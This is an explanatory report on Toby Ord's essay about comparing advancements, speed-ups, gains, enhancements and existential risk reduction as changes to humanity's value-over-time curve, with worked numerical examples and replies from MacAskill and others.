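# Toby Ord's "Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory": comparing progress, better values and existential risk reduction

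## The value of the future as the area under a curve

*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* is an essay by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book about the risks to humanity's entire future. Ord released the essay online in July 2023, and Oxford University Press published it in 2025 as chapter 13 of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. The essay sets out a way to compare the effects that people alive today could have on the far future. Ord is mainly interested in how reducing existential risk compares with alternatives such as advancing progress or improving the values that guide humanity.

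Longtermism is, roughly, the view that influencing the longterm future for the better is a key moral priority of our time. Greaves and colleagues contrast it with calls to take a long view of climate change or poverty, which usually mean planning for decades or perhaps a century, whereas longtermists think about thousands or millions of years. Much of their attention has gone to existential risks, which Ord defines as risks of irrevocably destroying humanity's longterm potential, through extinction or through a collapse of civilization with no recovery. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, name nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence and biotechnology as areas of concern. Such a catastrophe could happen within our lifetimes and nobody could undo it, but people can act now to prevent it, so work aimed at the next few decades can affect everything that comes later.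 It is less obvious whether anything else people do now has effects on that scale.

### The curve and its parameters

Ord graphs the value humanity produces per year against time in years. He writes v(t) for the height at time t and calls the whole curve humanity's trajectory. Since the height is value per year and the width is years, the area under the curve is the total value produced. One's theory of value determines what the height represents. For a classical utilitarian, it is all the happiness in the world at that time minus all the suffering. Someone else might subtract for inequality at that time, or add for art, knowledge or the natural environment.

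To put numbers to the symbols, this report uses an invented trajectory that is not one of Ord's. Later calculations use the same numbers. Humanity lasts another 1,000,000 years. The height of the curve rises in a straight line from 1 to 10 over the first 10,000 years, then stays at 10 until the end. One unit is the value humanity produces in a year at its present level.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
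|---|---|---|
| v₀ | height of the curve now | 1 |
| v_τ | height at the end | 10 |
| τ | years from now until humanity's future ends | 1,000,000 |
| v̄ | average height from now until the end | 9.955 |
| V | total value of the future, v̄τ | 9,955,000 |

During the climb the height averages 5.5, so those 10,000 years contribute 55,000 units. The plateau contributes 10 units a year for 990,000 years, or 9,900,000 units in total. Dividing the sum by a million years gives v̄. The formula V = v̄τ replaces the curve with a rectangle of the same width and area.

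The formula also shows how the future could outweigh the present. The next 100 years are worth roughly 100 × v₀, if the height of the curve changes little in that time. The whole future is therefore worth (v̄/v₀) × (τ/100) times as much as the present century. The first factor is the value of an average century relative to ours, and the second is the number of centuries. In the example they are 9.955 and 10,000, so the whole future is worth about 99,550 times as much as the present century, and nearly all of that ratio comes from duration.

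Ord thinks the curve's duration and height could each be enormous. A typical species lasts roughly a million years, the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion more, and descendants who moved to younger or longer-lived stars could last at least a thousand times longer again. The height could grow because people's best experiences are far better than their average ones, which leaves a lot of room for better lives, and because the Milky Way has more than 100 billion planets that could support more lives. Whether a larger population makes a time more valuable is disputed. Ord grants that someone arguing only for longtermism would do better to rely on duration, the less controversial factor. He keeps both because the value of some actions grows with only one of them.

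The philosopher William MacAskill, Ord's co-author on *Moral Uncertainty*, complained that the term "existential risk" blurs the two factors. Extinction reduces τ, while a permanent lapse into a bad form of society might reduce v̄ without shortening τ. MacAskill would rather treat survival and the quality of the surviving future as separate aims, and in *Better Futures* (2025) he argued that the second deserves much more attention.

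### What the measure assumes

Ord needs value to be at least roughly quantitative, so that it makes sense to add it up. *Incommensurability and intransitivity in longtermism*, a response to the volume, criticizes him and other contributors for assuming that all futures fit on a single metric. The response draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of parity. Two options are on a par when neither is better but they are not equal. If a more just future and a happier one were on a par, no pair of numbers would describe them correctly. Ord's "roughly" allows for imprecise numbers, but it does not answer this objection. He does concede that if parts of morality have nothing to do with value, such as unbreakable rules or personal freedoms, his method does not cover them.

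He also assumes that value is separable across time, meaning that one can assign each contribution to a date and then sum over dates. Several views in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes with different numbers of people, meet this condition:

- the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing;
- the critical-level view, on which an extra life counts as an improvement only above some threshold of wellbeing;
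- a version of the average view that takes the average wellbeing at each time and sums those averages;
- some person-affecting views, which tie value to how outcomes affect particular people;
- views on which each additional person alive at a given time adds less than the one before.

The condition rules out ranking futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. A century whose people have a wellbeing of 5 would raise that average if everyone else averaged 3 but lower it if everyone else averaged 8, so the century has no value of its own to plot. For the same reason, Ord excludes views on which extra people matter less as the total number of people across all time grows.

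Discounting means giving less weight to costs and benefits the later they come. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since people can invest it and an extra dollar does less for the rich than for the poor. Neither reason applies to a curve that already measures value directly. That leaves pure time preference, a preference for having value sooner just because it is sooner, which Ord sets at zero. He cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, and he adds the moral argument for treating people equally whenever they live.

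The choice of discount rate greatly affects the result. In a later essay on discounting, Ord reports that philosophers almost uniformly favor a rate of zero, while economists by default use a rate such as 1 percent a year. At 1 percent, a stream of damages that begins in 500 years and lasts a billion years counts for less than one year of the same damages today. In the example trajectory, a 1 percent rate shrinks the total from 9,955,000 units to about 109. The plateau, which made up over 99 percent of the undiscounted value, then contributes almost nothing, and about 60 percent of the remaining value falls within the first century.

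After reading a paper by the economist Charles Jones on weighing growth from AI against existential risk, Ord found a kind of comparison in which the discount rate makes no difference. Suppose humanity survives the introduction of a technology with probability s, and the technology then multiplies everyone's quality of life by k at every later time. If the future without the technology has value V, the expected value with it is s × k × V, so the gamble breaks even when s = 1/k. Discounting changes V, but V cancels. The result is uncomfortable because it implies that a tenfold improvement would offset a 90 percent chance of extinction when the only alternative is never to have the technology. If people can wait and develop it more safely, they have to weigh years of delay against risk, and the discount rate matters again.

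Without discounting, an endless future could have infinite value, which would prevent meaningful comparisons. Ord avoids this by considering only futures of finite length. This restriction loses little generality, because the length τ can be arbitrarily large and he can examine how each result changes as τ grows.

Finally, Ord compares outcomes one at a time. Each curve shows a single way history could go, with a definite end, and doesn't include probabilities. To account for the chance that humanity dies out early, which is a good reason to expect less value from later centuries, Ord would then assign probabilities to many such curves. He mostly leaves this extension for later work.

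### Whose value counts

The curve is supposed to show the value of humanity. When Ord released the essay, MacAskill and other readers questioned his use of the word "humanity", which MacAskill found vague. It might or might not cover a species that evolves from ours, uploaded human minds, AI systems that share human aims, or AI systems that do not share them but still bring about things of value. He also worried that the curve leaves out civilizations that might replace ours. Suppose that, if humans died out, another species capable of technology would very probably evolve on Earth, or aliens would very probably settle the same stars, and that their civilization would be about as good as ours. Preventing human extinction would then mostly change who uses the resources of Earth and those stars.

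Ord replied that he uses "humanity" broadly, as he had in *The Precipice*, to include any worthy successors. He has in mind beings who can steer the future and whose own lives matter morally. He excludes aliens and any independent species that evolves on Earth later, though our effects on them should count. The curve is meant to track what follows from choices within our control, not all the value in the universe. This settles most of the boundary cases, but it does not answer MacAskill's point about replacement, because the drop to zero at extinction overstates the loss if something comparable would have followed.

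Ord wants animals' wellbeing to count in moral decisions, but he notes in the essay that including it here would require adjusting what v(t) represents. In the discussion, he suggested letting the curve show humanity's effects on the value of all beings' lives. The curve might then continue after human extinction, with a shape that depends on what humans had done before. He prefers a measure that drops to zero at extinction because it is much easier to work with. The choice matters because v₀ could be negative today if the suffering of farmed animals counts, and that can reverse the conclusion about progress.

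The arithmetic works with negative values, since area below the axis is subtracted, but the rules of thumb may not. Another reader pointed out that when Ord summarizes some changes as good and others as bad, he assumes that the curve lies mostly above the axis. A higher v̄ is always an improvement, but a longer τ is an improvement only if the added years are good. Ord also treats the future after an existential catastrophe as worth approximately nothing. This is a fair approximation for extinction, but not for a catastrophe followed by a vast future full of suffering, perhaps under AI systems that promote it. He accepted this as a limitation of the current model.

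### Earlier work and the question of novelty

Ord credits earlier descriptions of humanity's course over time. Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* compared bringing progress forward with reducing existential risk, the comparison Ord cares about most. According to Greaves and MacAskill's summary in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Bostrom argued that total utilitarians should maximize the chance that humanity ultimately settles space. Nick Beckstead argued more broadly in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), that what matters most, in expectation, is doing what is best for the general trajectory of our descendants over millions of years or longer. Part of Ord's vocabulary comes from Beckstead's key concepts, which included "speeding up development" and "trajectory changes".

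Before Ord, Beckstead and, in a separate 2013 paper, Bostrom suggested treating civilization as a point that moves through a many-dimensional space as its technology, coordination and wisdom change. Bostrom in that paper, and Seth Baum and colleagues in 2019, also graphed a single dimension, such as technological capacity, which helped them distinguish scenarios like stagnation, collapse with a later recovery, and brief success before extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt came closest to Ord's mathematics in 2015, when he modeled a shift of progress to an earlier date in much the same way, but for the growth of a social movement.

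Ord put value itself on the vertical axis so that areas could be compared. One reader doubted that this was new, asking how else anyone could think about the value of the future except by adding up value over time. The reader has a point about the integral. Economists who study optimal growth sum flows of utility over time, as Ord acknowledges, and Sittler's *The expected value of the long-term future* develops a simple mathematical model to clarify the empirical assumptions behind longtermism. Ord adds a way to value certain changes to the curve without knowing its shape. Nobody knows that shape, so the integral would be of little practical use without such a result.

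### Small changes, contingency and the end date

The result applies to marginal changes, which are small relative to the whole future but can be large by ordinary standards. In the example, creating as much value as humanity now produces in a century would raise V by about a thousandth of one percent. Ord considers four idealized changes of this kind, which shift or stretch the curve horizontally or vertically. The value of each depends on only a few quantities, such as τ, v̄ and the heights of the curve at its two ends.

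Ord repeatedly asks whether a change is contingent, meaning that it would never have happened without the action. If a scientist makes a discovery that someone else would have made 20 years later, the world gets it 20 years earlier, and crediting the scientist with its benefits for the rest of time would be a large overestimate.

The other question is what fixes the end date. Ord calls the end time exogenous if the speed of progress does not affect it, as when the sun burns out or a large asteroid strikes. He calls it endogenous if humanity's own development causes the end, for example through a dangerous technology, so that faster progress also brings the end sooner. If all progress in the example came one year early, an exogenous end would still arrive in year 1,000,000, but an endogenous one would arrive in year 999,999.

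## Changing the timing of progress: advancements and speed-ups

Faster progress can make the future better or worse, depending mostly on whether it also changes the date humanity ends. Ord works this out for advancements, which put humanity a fixed time δt ahead of where it would have been at every later date, and for speed-ups, which take humanity through every later stage faster, so its lead keeps growing.

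### Advancements

An advancement replaces v(t) with v(t + δt). This roughly models bringing forward all kinds of progress together, social and moral as well as technological. Ord thinks advancing progress by a full year would be very hard, perhaps taking something like the entire effort of everyone alive for a year, so he expects realistic advancements to be closer to days.

To value one, he cuts the area under the curve into three pieces:

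- A is the area under the first δt from now.
- B is the area from then until τ.
- C is the area under the δt just after τ, where the curve would have gone if humanity had not ended.

By default, humanity gets A + B. With an advancement it skips A and starts at B. If the end time is exogenous, humanity finishes B with δt to spare and goes on to C, so the future is worth B + C and the change in value is C − A. As long as the curve changes little within δt, both pieces are close to thin rectangles, A with height v₀ and C with height v_τ. Therefore:

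δV ≈ (v_τ − v₀)δt

If the end time is endogenous, the end also comes δt sooner and humanity never reaches C. It gets B alone, so the change is −A:

δV ≈ −v₀δt

In the example trajectory, which climbs from 1 to 10 and then stays there, a one-year advancement is worth about +9 with an exogenous end and −1 with an endogenous one. If v(t) changes by less than 5 percent a year, the rectangles used in this approximation are within 5 percent of the true areas for any advancement of up to a year.

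Neither formula contains τ, which is surprising for a change that lasts as long as humanity does. The example shows why. During the climb, being a year ahead makes each year better by one year's growth, or 0.0009 units, and over 10,000 years these improvements add up to 9 units. On the plateau, being a year ahead makes no difference, so even a billion-year plateau would leave the total at 9. On any curve, the yearly improvements sum to the total rise from v₀ to v_τ, however long that rise takes. With an endogenous end, humanity gains the same 9 units but loses a final year worth 10, for a net change of −1.

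A delay is a negative advancement, so a small delay is good in almost exactly the cases where a small advancement would be bad.

### Speed-ups

If a better way of organizing society let people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, that would be a speed-up with γt = 1.01. A speed-up compresses the whole future curve horizontally, so humanity reaches the end of its original trajectory at τ/γt.

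The compressed curve has the same average height as before, v̄. If the end time is exogenous, a fraction 1 − 1/γt of humanity's time is left over, and humanity spends it at a height of about v_τ. Those extra years are better than average by v_τ − v̄, so:

δV ≈ (v_τ − v̄)(1 − 1/γt)τ

If the end time is endogenous, humanity loses those years altogether:

δV = −v̄(1 − 1/γt)τ

In the example, a 1 percent speed-up involves about 9,901 years. If the end time is exogenous, each of these years is worth 0.045 units more than the average year, for a total gain of about 446 units. If the end time is endogenous, humanity loses 9,901 years worth 9.955 units each, for a total loss of about 98,564 units. A speed-up with an exogenous end time is good only if the curve ends above its average, so it would be bad for a civilization that ends in a long decline.

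Both formulas contain τ, but if the trajectory has a plateau, lengthening it leaves the gain at 446 and increases the possible loss almost in proportion to τ. The gain stays the same because v̄ gets closer to 10 as τ grows, which keeps (v_τ − v̄)τ fixed at 45,000 units, the total amount by which the climb falls short of the plateau.

A true speed-up also has to be contingent, meaning that it would not have happened later anyway. Suppose someone causes the 1 percent speed-up today, but it would otherwise have happened in 100 years. After those 100 years, humanity is about one year ahead of where it would have been, and from then on it progresses at the same rate either way. The person has caused an advancement of about a year, worth roughly +9 in the example instead of +446.

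Ord thinks the agricultural revolution would probably have happened anyway. It greatly sped up human progress, but farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world. Scholars disagree more about whether the industrial revolution would have happened at all if it had not started the way it did. The phonetic alphabet is a possible example of a contingent speed-up, because it appeared only once and its main effect may have been to speed up progress.

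MacAskill doubted that any present action could speed up the entire future, unless that future is short. He expects v(t) to reach a plateau or some hard limit on how fast it can grow, such as the rate at which people can settle other stars. What looks like a speed-up today would then only bring the plateau forward. Ord replied that this would still be a speed-up, though it would matter only before the plateau. He also suggested that settlers who traveled at 76 percent of the speed of light instead of 75 percent would speed up the growth of value, but he couldn't see how anyone today could bring that about, or why later people wouldn't do it themselves. He does not consider speed-ups a promising goal for current work, and included them partly because people often confuse them with advancements.

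### *On the Value of Advancing Progress*

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (June 2024), Ord used the result for advancements to challenge a common argument for progress. The argument is that science, technology and better values have made people's lives longer, freer and more prosperous, so a burst of progress that put humanity a year ahead would make life better at almost every later date. This assumes that humanity's trajectory continues indefinitely. If the future is finite and the end also comes a year sooner, humanity lives through the same good years except the one it skipped. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving.

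Ord finds both kinds of ending plausible. Civilization could be ended by an outside cause, such as an asteroid. It could also decline under accumulated bureaucracy, use up its resources too early or destroy itself in a nuclear war, and progress could hasten any of these three. Historical evidence that progress has improved lives cannot show which kind of ending lies ahead.

Ord suggests that economists missed the problem because progress often continues forever in their models. Each year's improvement can then come at the expense of the following year's without end, which reminds him of a Ponzi scheme. Discounting also hides the problem. Someone who cares less about later people can still favor an advancement that lowers total value, but only because its benefits come sooner.

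Ord compares the default path with the same path shifted earlier, so his argument doesn't show that stagnation would be better than progress. He thinks the case for advancing progress has a gap that its advocates need to fill, but he says explicitly that he isn't arguing that advancing progress is bad. He doesn't estimate which kind of ending is more likely.

One way to fill it is to weigh the two possibilities. Let p be the probability that the end is exogenous. The expected value of an advancement is

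p(v_τ − v₀)δt − (1 − p)v₀δt = (p·v_τ − v₀)δt

Humanity always gives up a period at its present height, and with probability p it gains a period at the final height. The advancement is good in expectation when p is greater than v₀/v_τ. In the example, this threshold is 10 percent, which is also the figure Ord gives for a future whose final years are ten times as good as present ones. He calls this a promising way to save the expected value of progress. If the final years were a thousand times as good, p would only need to be greater than 0.1 percent.

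The same calculation is much less favorable to speed-ups. A speed-up gives up years of average height rather than years at the present height, so p must exceed v̄/v_τ. This threshold is 99.55 percent in the example, because the curve is at its top for most of the future.

### Are the better futures the ones with exogenous ends?

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a blog reply to Ord, argues for acting as if humanity's end will be exogenous, meaning caused by an outside event. A civilization that destroys itself is probably less spread out in space, more centralized and worse governed than one that lasts until such an event, and it probably ends earlier. Worlds with exogenous ends would then hold most of the value, so people should do what works best in those worlds, which is to advance progress.

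The value of an advancement doesn't depend on total value, so total value doesn't support the conclusion. A world that lasts a thousand times longer at the same height gains no more from being a year ahead. The argument helps only to the extent that worlds with exogenous ends also reach greater heights, which raises v_τ and lowers the break-even probability. They may well do so, since a civilization spread across many star systems could produce far more value per year.

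The reply's author also sees ways the bet could fail. Endogenous ends might be 15 times as likely as exogenous ones, while worlds with exogenous ends are only 10 times as valuable. Faster progress might also make an endogenous end more likely. The author still leans toward accelerating technologies with no clear link to existential risk.

Another reply is that the skipped year is not a good one. A reader of Ord's essay argued that if the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives, and progress will eventually end factory farming, then people should want to skip the present. The formulas support this conclusion, since changing v₀ from 1 to −1 in the example makes a one-year advancement worth +1 with an endogenous end and about +11 with an exogenous one. Ord accepted that this could be correct, though few advocates of progress would want to defend it by claiming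 that civilization currently does more harm than good. The argument also works only if progress is what ends factory farming. If the practice would stop on a fixed date anyway, advancing everything else would not skip any of it, and greater wealth might raise demand for meat in the meantime.

### Randomness and skipped risk

A different objection is that no effect of present actions could last until the end of humanity. One reader pointed out that when researchers can measure the effects of an intervention, as in global health, those effects fade within years, decades or at most centuries. Another reader answered with a model in which progress rises and falls at random and the chance of extinction at any time depends only on the current level of progress.

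Let E₀ be the expected value of the future from the present level and E₁ the expected value from some higher level. Let W be the value humanity can expect to produce before it first reaches the higher level, and P the probability that it gets there at all. Then E₀ = W + P·E₁. An action that lifts humanity straight to the higher level replaces E₀ with E₁, so it changes expected value by

E₁ − E₀ = (1 − P)E₁ − W

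If humanity is certain to reach the higher level anyway, P is 1 and the action only loses W. This is the same result as in Ord's skipped track, even though no one in the model can predict what will happen on any particular date. Unpredictability alone is therefore not enough to justify advancing progress.

With a long future at stake, the conclusion holds only if P is extraordinarily close to 1, not just close, as the reader thought. Suppose the action skips one year and the future beyond that year is worth about as much as in the example. W is then about 1 and E₁ about 10 million, so the skip is beneficial if the year carried more than a one-in-ten-million risk of extinction. At a risk of 0.1 percent, skipping the year is worth nearly +10,000. Unlike the +9 for an ordinary advancement, this benefit grows with the length of the future, because it comes from a better chance of having that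 future.

The value of an advancement depends greatly on whether it avoids the risk of the period it skips. Ord distinguishes the survival curve, which gives the probability that humanity still exists at each date, from the hazard curve, which gives the hazard rate at each date. If the skipped year has a 0.1 percent risk, moving the survival curve one year earlier makes it start at 99.9 percent, so humanity faces the whole year's risk at once and skips only the year's value. Moving the hazard curve instead removes that year's risk, and survival starts at 100 percent.

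Ord links these cases to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between transition risk and state risk. Transition risk comes from taking a step, such as testing a dangerous new technology, no matter when humanity takes it. State risk builds up with time spent in a dangerous situation, such as living with large nuclear arsenals. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economics paper on pacing AI development, Gan (2026) explains that going more slowly gives state risk more time to build up but leaves the risk of each step unchanged. A complete pause removes transition risk while it lasts, but state risk continues.

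### *Existential Risk and Growth*

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that if any risky technology already exists, some growth is usually safer than none. Ord cites earlier versions of their paper in both of his essays. The mechanism is clearest in their December 2024 version, which starts with state risk only. The hazard rate depends on the level of technology, and technology passes through every level as it advances. The area under the hazard curve is the cumulative risk X, and the probability of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X). Faster progress reduces the risk accumulated at each level by shortening the time spent there. A sudden leap from one level to another removes the part of the hazard curve between them.

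Faster progress can lower long-run risk even when it looks dangerous at the time. If the next decade's technologies are riskier than today's, a leap forward raises the hazard rate immediately, but humanity would have faced that risk anyway. Stagnation holds the hazard rate at a fixed positive level forever, which makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to its state in 1924. Annual risk might be lower at first, but humanity would have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and if such setbacks were repeated enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

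Nothing so far implies that technology will ever become safe. To explain why it might, the paper adds a planner who can give up consumption for safety. When people are poor, extra consumption is very valuable, so the planner accepts new risks. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. Risk can therefore rise and then fall, like pollution in the "Kuznets curve" that economists use to describe growing economies. Long-run survival is possible in this model only if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer.

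In the paper's illustration, the hazard rate today is about 0.1 percent a year and rising, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-run survival. A ten-year leap raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If survival leads to a future like the example's, the increase is worth roughly 70,000 units, while skipping ten years at the present level loses about 10. But the result depends on a planner responding optimally and on chosen parameters, so it is an illustration of the mechanism, not an estimate of the actual benefit of growth.

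It also depends on advancing everything that affects risk together. If dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures keep improving at their usual pace, acceleration can raise cumulative risk, and in one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples it reduces the chance of survival to zero. If cumulative risk is already infinite, a temporary acceleration leaves the probability of surviving forever at zero but can still bring catastrophe sooner. Ord's measure counts those lost years, which don't affect the probability of surviving forever.

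Transition risk weakens the result further. In conference slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the pace of development raised to a power ζ. When ζ is 1, doubling the pace doubles the hazard rate but halves the time taken, so total risk stays the same unless policy changes. When ζ is 2, doubling the pace quadruples the hazard rate, so total risk doubles. This could happen if experiments are more dangerous when many run at once.

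The December 2025 version therefore looks for the growth rate that minimizes risk. The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner as saying that transition risk can make this rate finite, but that it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. Up to that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces cumulative risk, but beyond it, people have to accept more risk in exchange for more consumption. This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation, but it supports further acceleration only if the world is growing more slowly than the safest rate.

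Ord would welcome a successful argument of this kind, but he points out that it defends progress for making humanity last longer, not for making lives better. He also doubts that protection from natural disasters is enough to support the argument, since the fossil record suggests that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 1,000 per century, while progress seems to have introduced larger risks of its own.

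### Stagnation and selective progress

Some defenders of progress think societies can't stand still. As a reader of Ord's essay described this view, societies that stop advancing start to decline within decades or centuries, as institutions decay or populations shrink, and this decline leaves them more exposed to disasters of every kind. A related claim is that the world is more stable when the economy grows by 3 to 5 percent a year. Ord finds this plausible, but notes that it might justify raising growth from 2 percent and not from 5. If progress also brings humanity's end closer, these arguments would at most mean that people must accept a shorter future to avoid collapse.

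Another reader argued that in practice people can only advance particular parts of progress, so the uniform advancement in Ord's essay is not a real option. Ord uses the term "differential progress" for advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. He is open to it, but warns advocates of growth that it may not favor the kinds of progress they want to promote. If advancing everything would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the other parts is likely to be even worse than advancing everything. Scientific, technological and economic progress made nuclear weapons and climate change possible, so differential progress might mean delaying these kinds of progress while advancing moral and institutional progress.

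Separating different kinds of progress could be difficult. One reader objected that economic growth, peace and democratic values reinforce one another, so it is hard to advance one without the others. Discoveries also spread between fields in ways their discoverers don't foresee, as when early research on the atom led to weapons that could destroy cities. Choosing what to advance is easier when a technology's effect on risk is clear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make pathogens easier to engineer may well reduce the risk from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

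## Changing the value and the chance of the future: gains, enhancements and survival

Ord's other two idealized changes raise the curve without changing the timing of progress. A gain raises it by the same amount at every later date, and an enhancement by the same proportion. Enhancements have almost the same formula as reductions in existential risk, and MacAskill and Ord disagree about the boundary between the two.

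### Gains

A gain replaces v(t) with v(t) + δv. The average height rises from v̄ to v̄ + δv while the length stays the same, so the future is worth (v̄ + δv)τ and the change in value is:

δV = δv·τ

In the example trajectory, which climbs from 1 to 10 and lasts a million years, a gain of 0.01 is worth 10,000, while a one-year advancement is worth at most 9. The gain is worth more because it keeps adding value for as long as humanity lasts.

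Ord isn't sure how common gains are. Most lasting improvements to people's lives do more good when there are more people to benefit, so their value grows with the curve and they are enhancements. MacAskill gives the example of saving the panda. Suppose one in a billion future people would pay a dollar to see a living panda. A larger population would contain more of these people, so saving the species for their sake is probably an enhancement. If the species also has the same value in itself every year, whether or not anyone visits, saving it is a gain too. MacAskill's other possible gains were preserving historical records, Earth's ecosystem and places of natural importance such as Olympus Mons, a volcano on Mars.

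Benefits to people can also stay fixed in a few cases, such as when the population hardly changes, or when an improvement reaches everyone on Earth but nobody who lives elsewhere. Income can be another case. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, making everyone 1 percent richer adds the same amount to each person's wellbeing however rich they already are.

Even a preserved species or painting counts as a gain only if having it for twice as long is twice as good, which Ord finds plausible but not certain. It also has to last as long as the future does. Some possible futures continue far beyond the lifetime of the Sun, and even a well-preserved site might wear away long before they end.

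### Enhancements

An enhancement replaces v(t) with γv·v(t). Multiplying every height by γv multiplies the area by γv as well, so:

δV = (γv − 1)v̄τ

In the example, a 1 percent enhancement is worth 99,550. It adds 0.01 units this year, as the gain did, but 0.1 units a year once humanity reaches the plateau. An enhancement is worth more than a gain when γv − 1 is greater than δv/v̄, a comparison that doesn't depend on the length of the future. To match a 1 percent enhancement in the example, a gain would have to add about 0.1 units a year, a tenth of everything humanity now produces in a year.

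Ord's examples include better health, technology or social structures that improve everyone's quality of life by a modest proportion. Better moral understanding or stronger moral motivation would also count, if people then produced systematically better outcomes. On some views in population ethics, a proportional increase in the number of people alive at each time would count too.

### Survival

To compare these changes with existential risk reduction, Ord treats all near-term risk as if it occurred now. Either a catastrophe makes the future worth about nothing, or humanity survives and follows its default trajectory, which has value V. If the probability of survival is p, the expected value of the future is pV. An action that multiplies this probability by γp adds (γp − 1)pV to the expected value.

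Gains and enhancements also come to nothing if humanity doesn't survive, so p multiplies their expected value too. Since p doesn't affect how the options compare, Ord leaves it out:

δV = (γp − 1)v̄τ

In Ord's illustration, an action raises the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent. The survival factor is 81/80 = 1.0125, so the action is worth about 124,438 on this scale for the example trajectory. The actual increase in expected value is 99,550, which is 1 percent of the value of the whole future.

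| Change | On Ord's scale | Expected value with an 80% chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 0.01 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| 1% enhancement | 99,550 | 79,640 |
| Survival from 80% to 81% | 124,438 | 99,550 |

The survival change is worth 1.25 times as much as the enhancement in both columns.

Treating the risk as immediate is fairly accurate if the dangerous period is shorter than about 1 percent of humanity's future. Treating the aftermath as worthless also makes little difference. Ord thinks at most about a tenth of V could remain after an existential catastrophe. If that much remained, preventing the catastrophe would be worth 10 percent less than the formula gives.

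MacAskill objected to the word "survival" because an existential catastrophe can leave people alive. Ord replied that he meant an 80 percent chance that humanity's potential survives the threat.

### Combined changes and changes that fade

A real action could do several of these things at once. Ord's general formula for the new curve is:

v*(t) = γv·v(γt·t + δt) + δv

The terms δt and γt inside the brackets shift the curve in time and compress it, while γv and δv outside the brackets stretch it vertically and lift it. Setting a γ to 1 or a δ to 0 removes that change. A 1 percent enhancement together with a one-year advancement and an exogenous end would be worth about 99,559, almost all of it from the enhancement. Ord suspects that the separate changes are more useful than the general formula, because combining them makes it harder to see how an action helps.

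The formula also treats every change as permanent. For changes that fade, Ord introduces a decay curve d(t), which starts at 1 and falls over time. It can reach zero on a fixed date, approach zero gradually or settle at a lower positive level. Suppose the 1 percent enhancement fades exponentially, losing about 63 percent of its remaining strength every century. Its value in the example drops from 99,550 to about 1.1. If it fades in the same way but settles at a tenth of its original strength, it is still worth nearly 10,000, almost all of which comes from the tenth that never fades.

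A temporary advancement is worth (v_e − v₀)δt, where v_e is the height of the curve when the effect ends. It does the most good if it lasts until humanity's peak and then stops, because people then reach the peak sooner without hastening the decline. Whether humanity's end time is exogenous or endogenous no longer matters, because the default trajectory resumes before then.

Vasco Grilo, the reader who pointed out that measured effects fade within centuries, thinks this is strong evidence against any permanent effects. Ord agrees that most actions have no permanent effect, and adds that most people aren't aiming for one. But some developments have clearly lasted. Nobody had electrical appliances before the 19th century, and people may now have them for as long as humanity exists.

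It is harder to tell what difference any one person made. Without the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, the work that built on his discoveries would have come later, even if others had eventually made them. Ord doubts that Maxwell's effect will reach zero until people have discovered practically everything that follows from electromagnetism, though it could shrink before then. He would like to see more attempts to measure such effects. Existing measurements can't settle the question, because researchers can't observe whether an intervention made today will still matter in a thousand years.

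Extinction is the hardest case for Grilo, since its effects can't fade. Another reader argued that if an action has a probability p of causing extinction, and the expected value of a year 500 years from now is U, the action lowers that value by pU, which is negligible only if p or U is tiny. Grilo answered that p is tiny for any action anyone could realistically take, and estimated the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in ten million. Eliminating a risk that small would be worth only about 1 unit in the example, which is less than a one-year advancement with an exogenous end would be worth. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the risk is.

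### Contingency and lock-in

An enhancement is worth its full value only if it is contingent, meaning that it would not have happened otherwise. If the 1 percent enhancement would have happened anyway in 100 years, causing it today adds 1 percent to the value of one century, or about 1 unit in the example. Ord considers this a serious challenge for many proposed enhancements, because later generations will have their own reasons to improve health, institutions and moral understanding. Reducing existential risk meets this condition much more easily, because an existential catastrophe is by definition irreversible, or nearly so.

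Enhancements could also meet the test if values, institutions or the distribution of power will be locked in for a very long time. If humanity's guiding values become permanent at some date, people can improve them only before then.

MacAskill thought Ord's essay gave enhancements too little attention. He agreed that people should initially be more doubtful about the lasting effects of enhancements than about those of preventing extinction. But he argued that improvements may never come by themselves, because the people in charge later may not want them. He imagined one society run by hedonists, who value only pleasure and the absence of suffering, and another run by people who value the satisfaction of preferences. Even if the hedonists would produce more value, the other society would have no reason to switch unless its members wanted to. MacAskill concluded that Ord's doubt relies on a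 strong form of moral internalism, on which future people will discover the moral truth and act on it.

Ord replied that he might count permanent control by people with the wrong moral view as an existential catastrophe. Preventing it would then be existential risk reduction, not an enhancement. MacAskill's lock-in would have to be only partial or do less damage for its prevention to count as an enhancement. Of the marginal changes in the essay, Ord is most excited about reducing existential risk, followed by enhancements.

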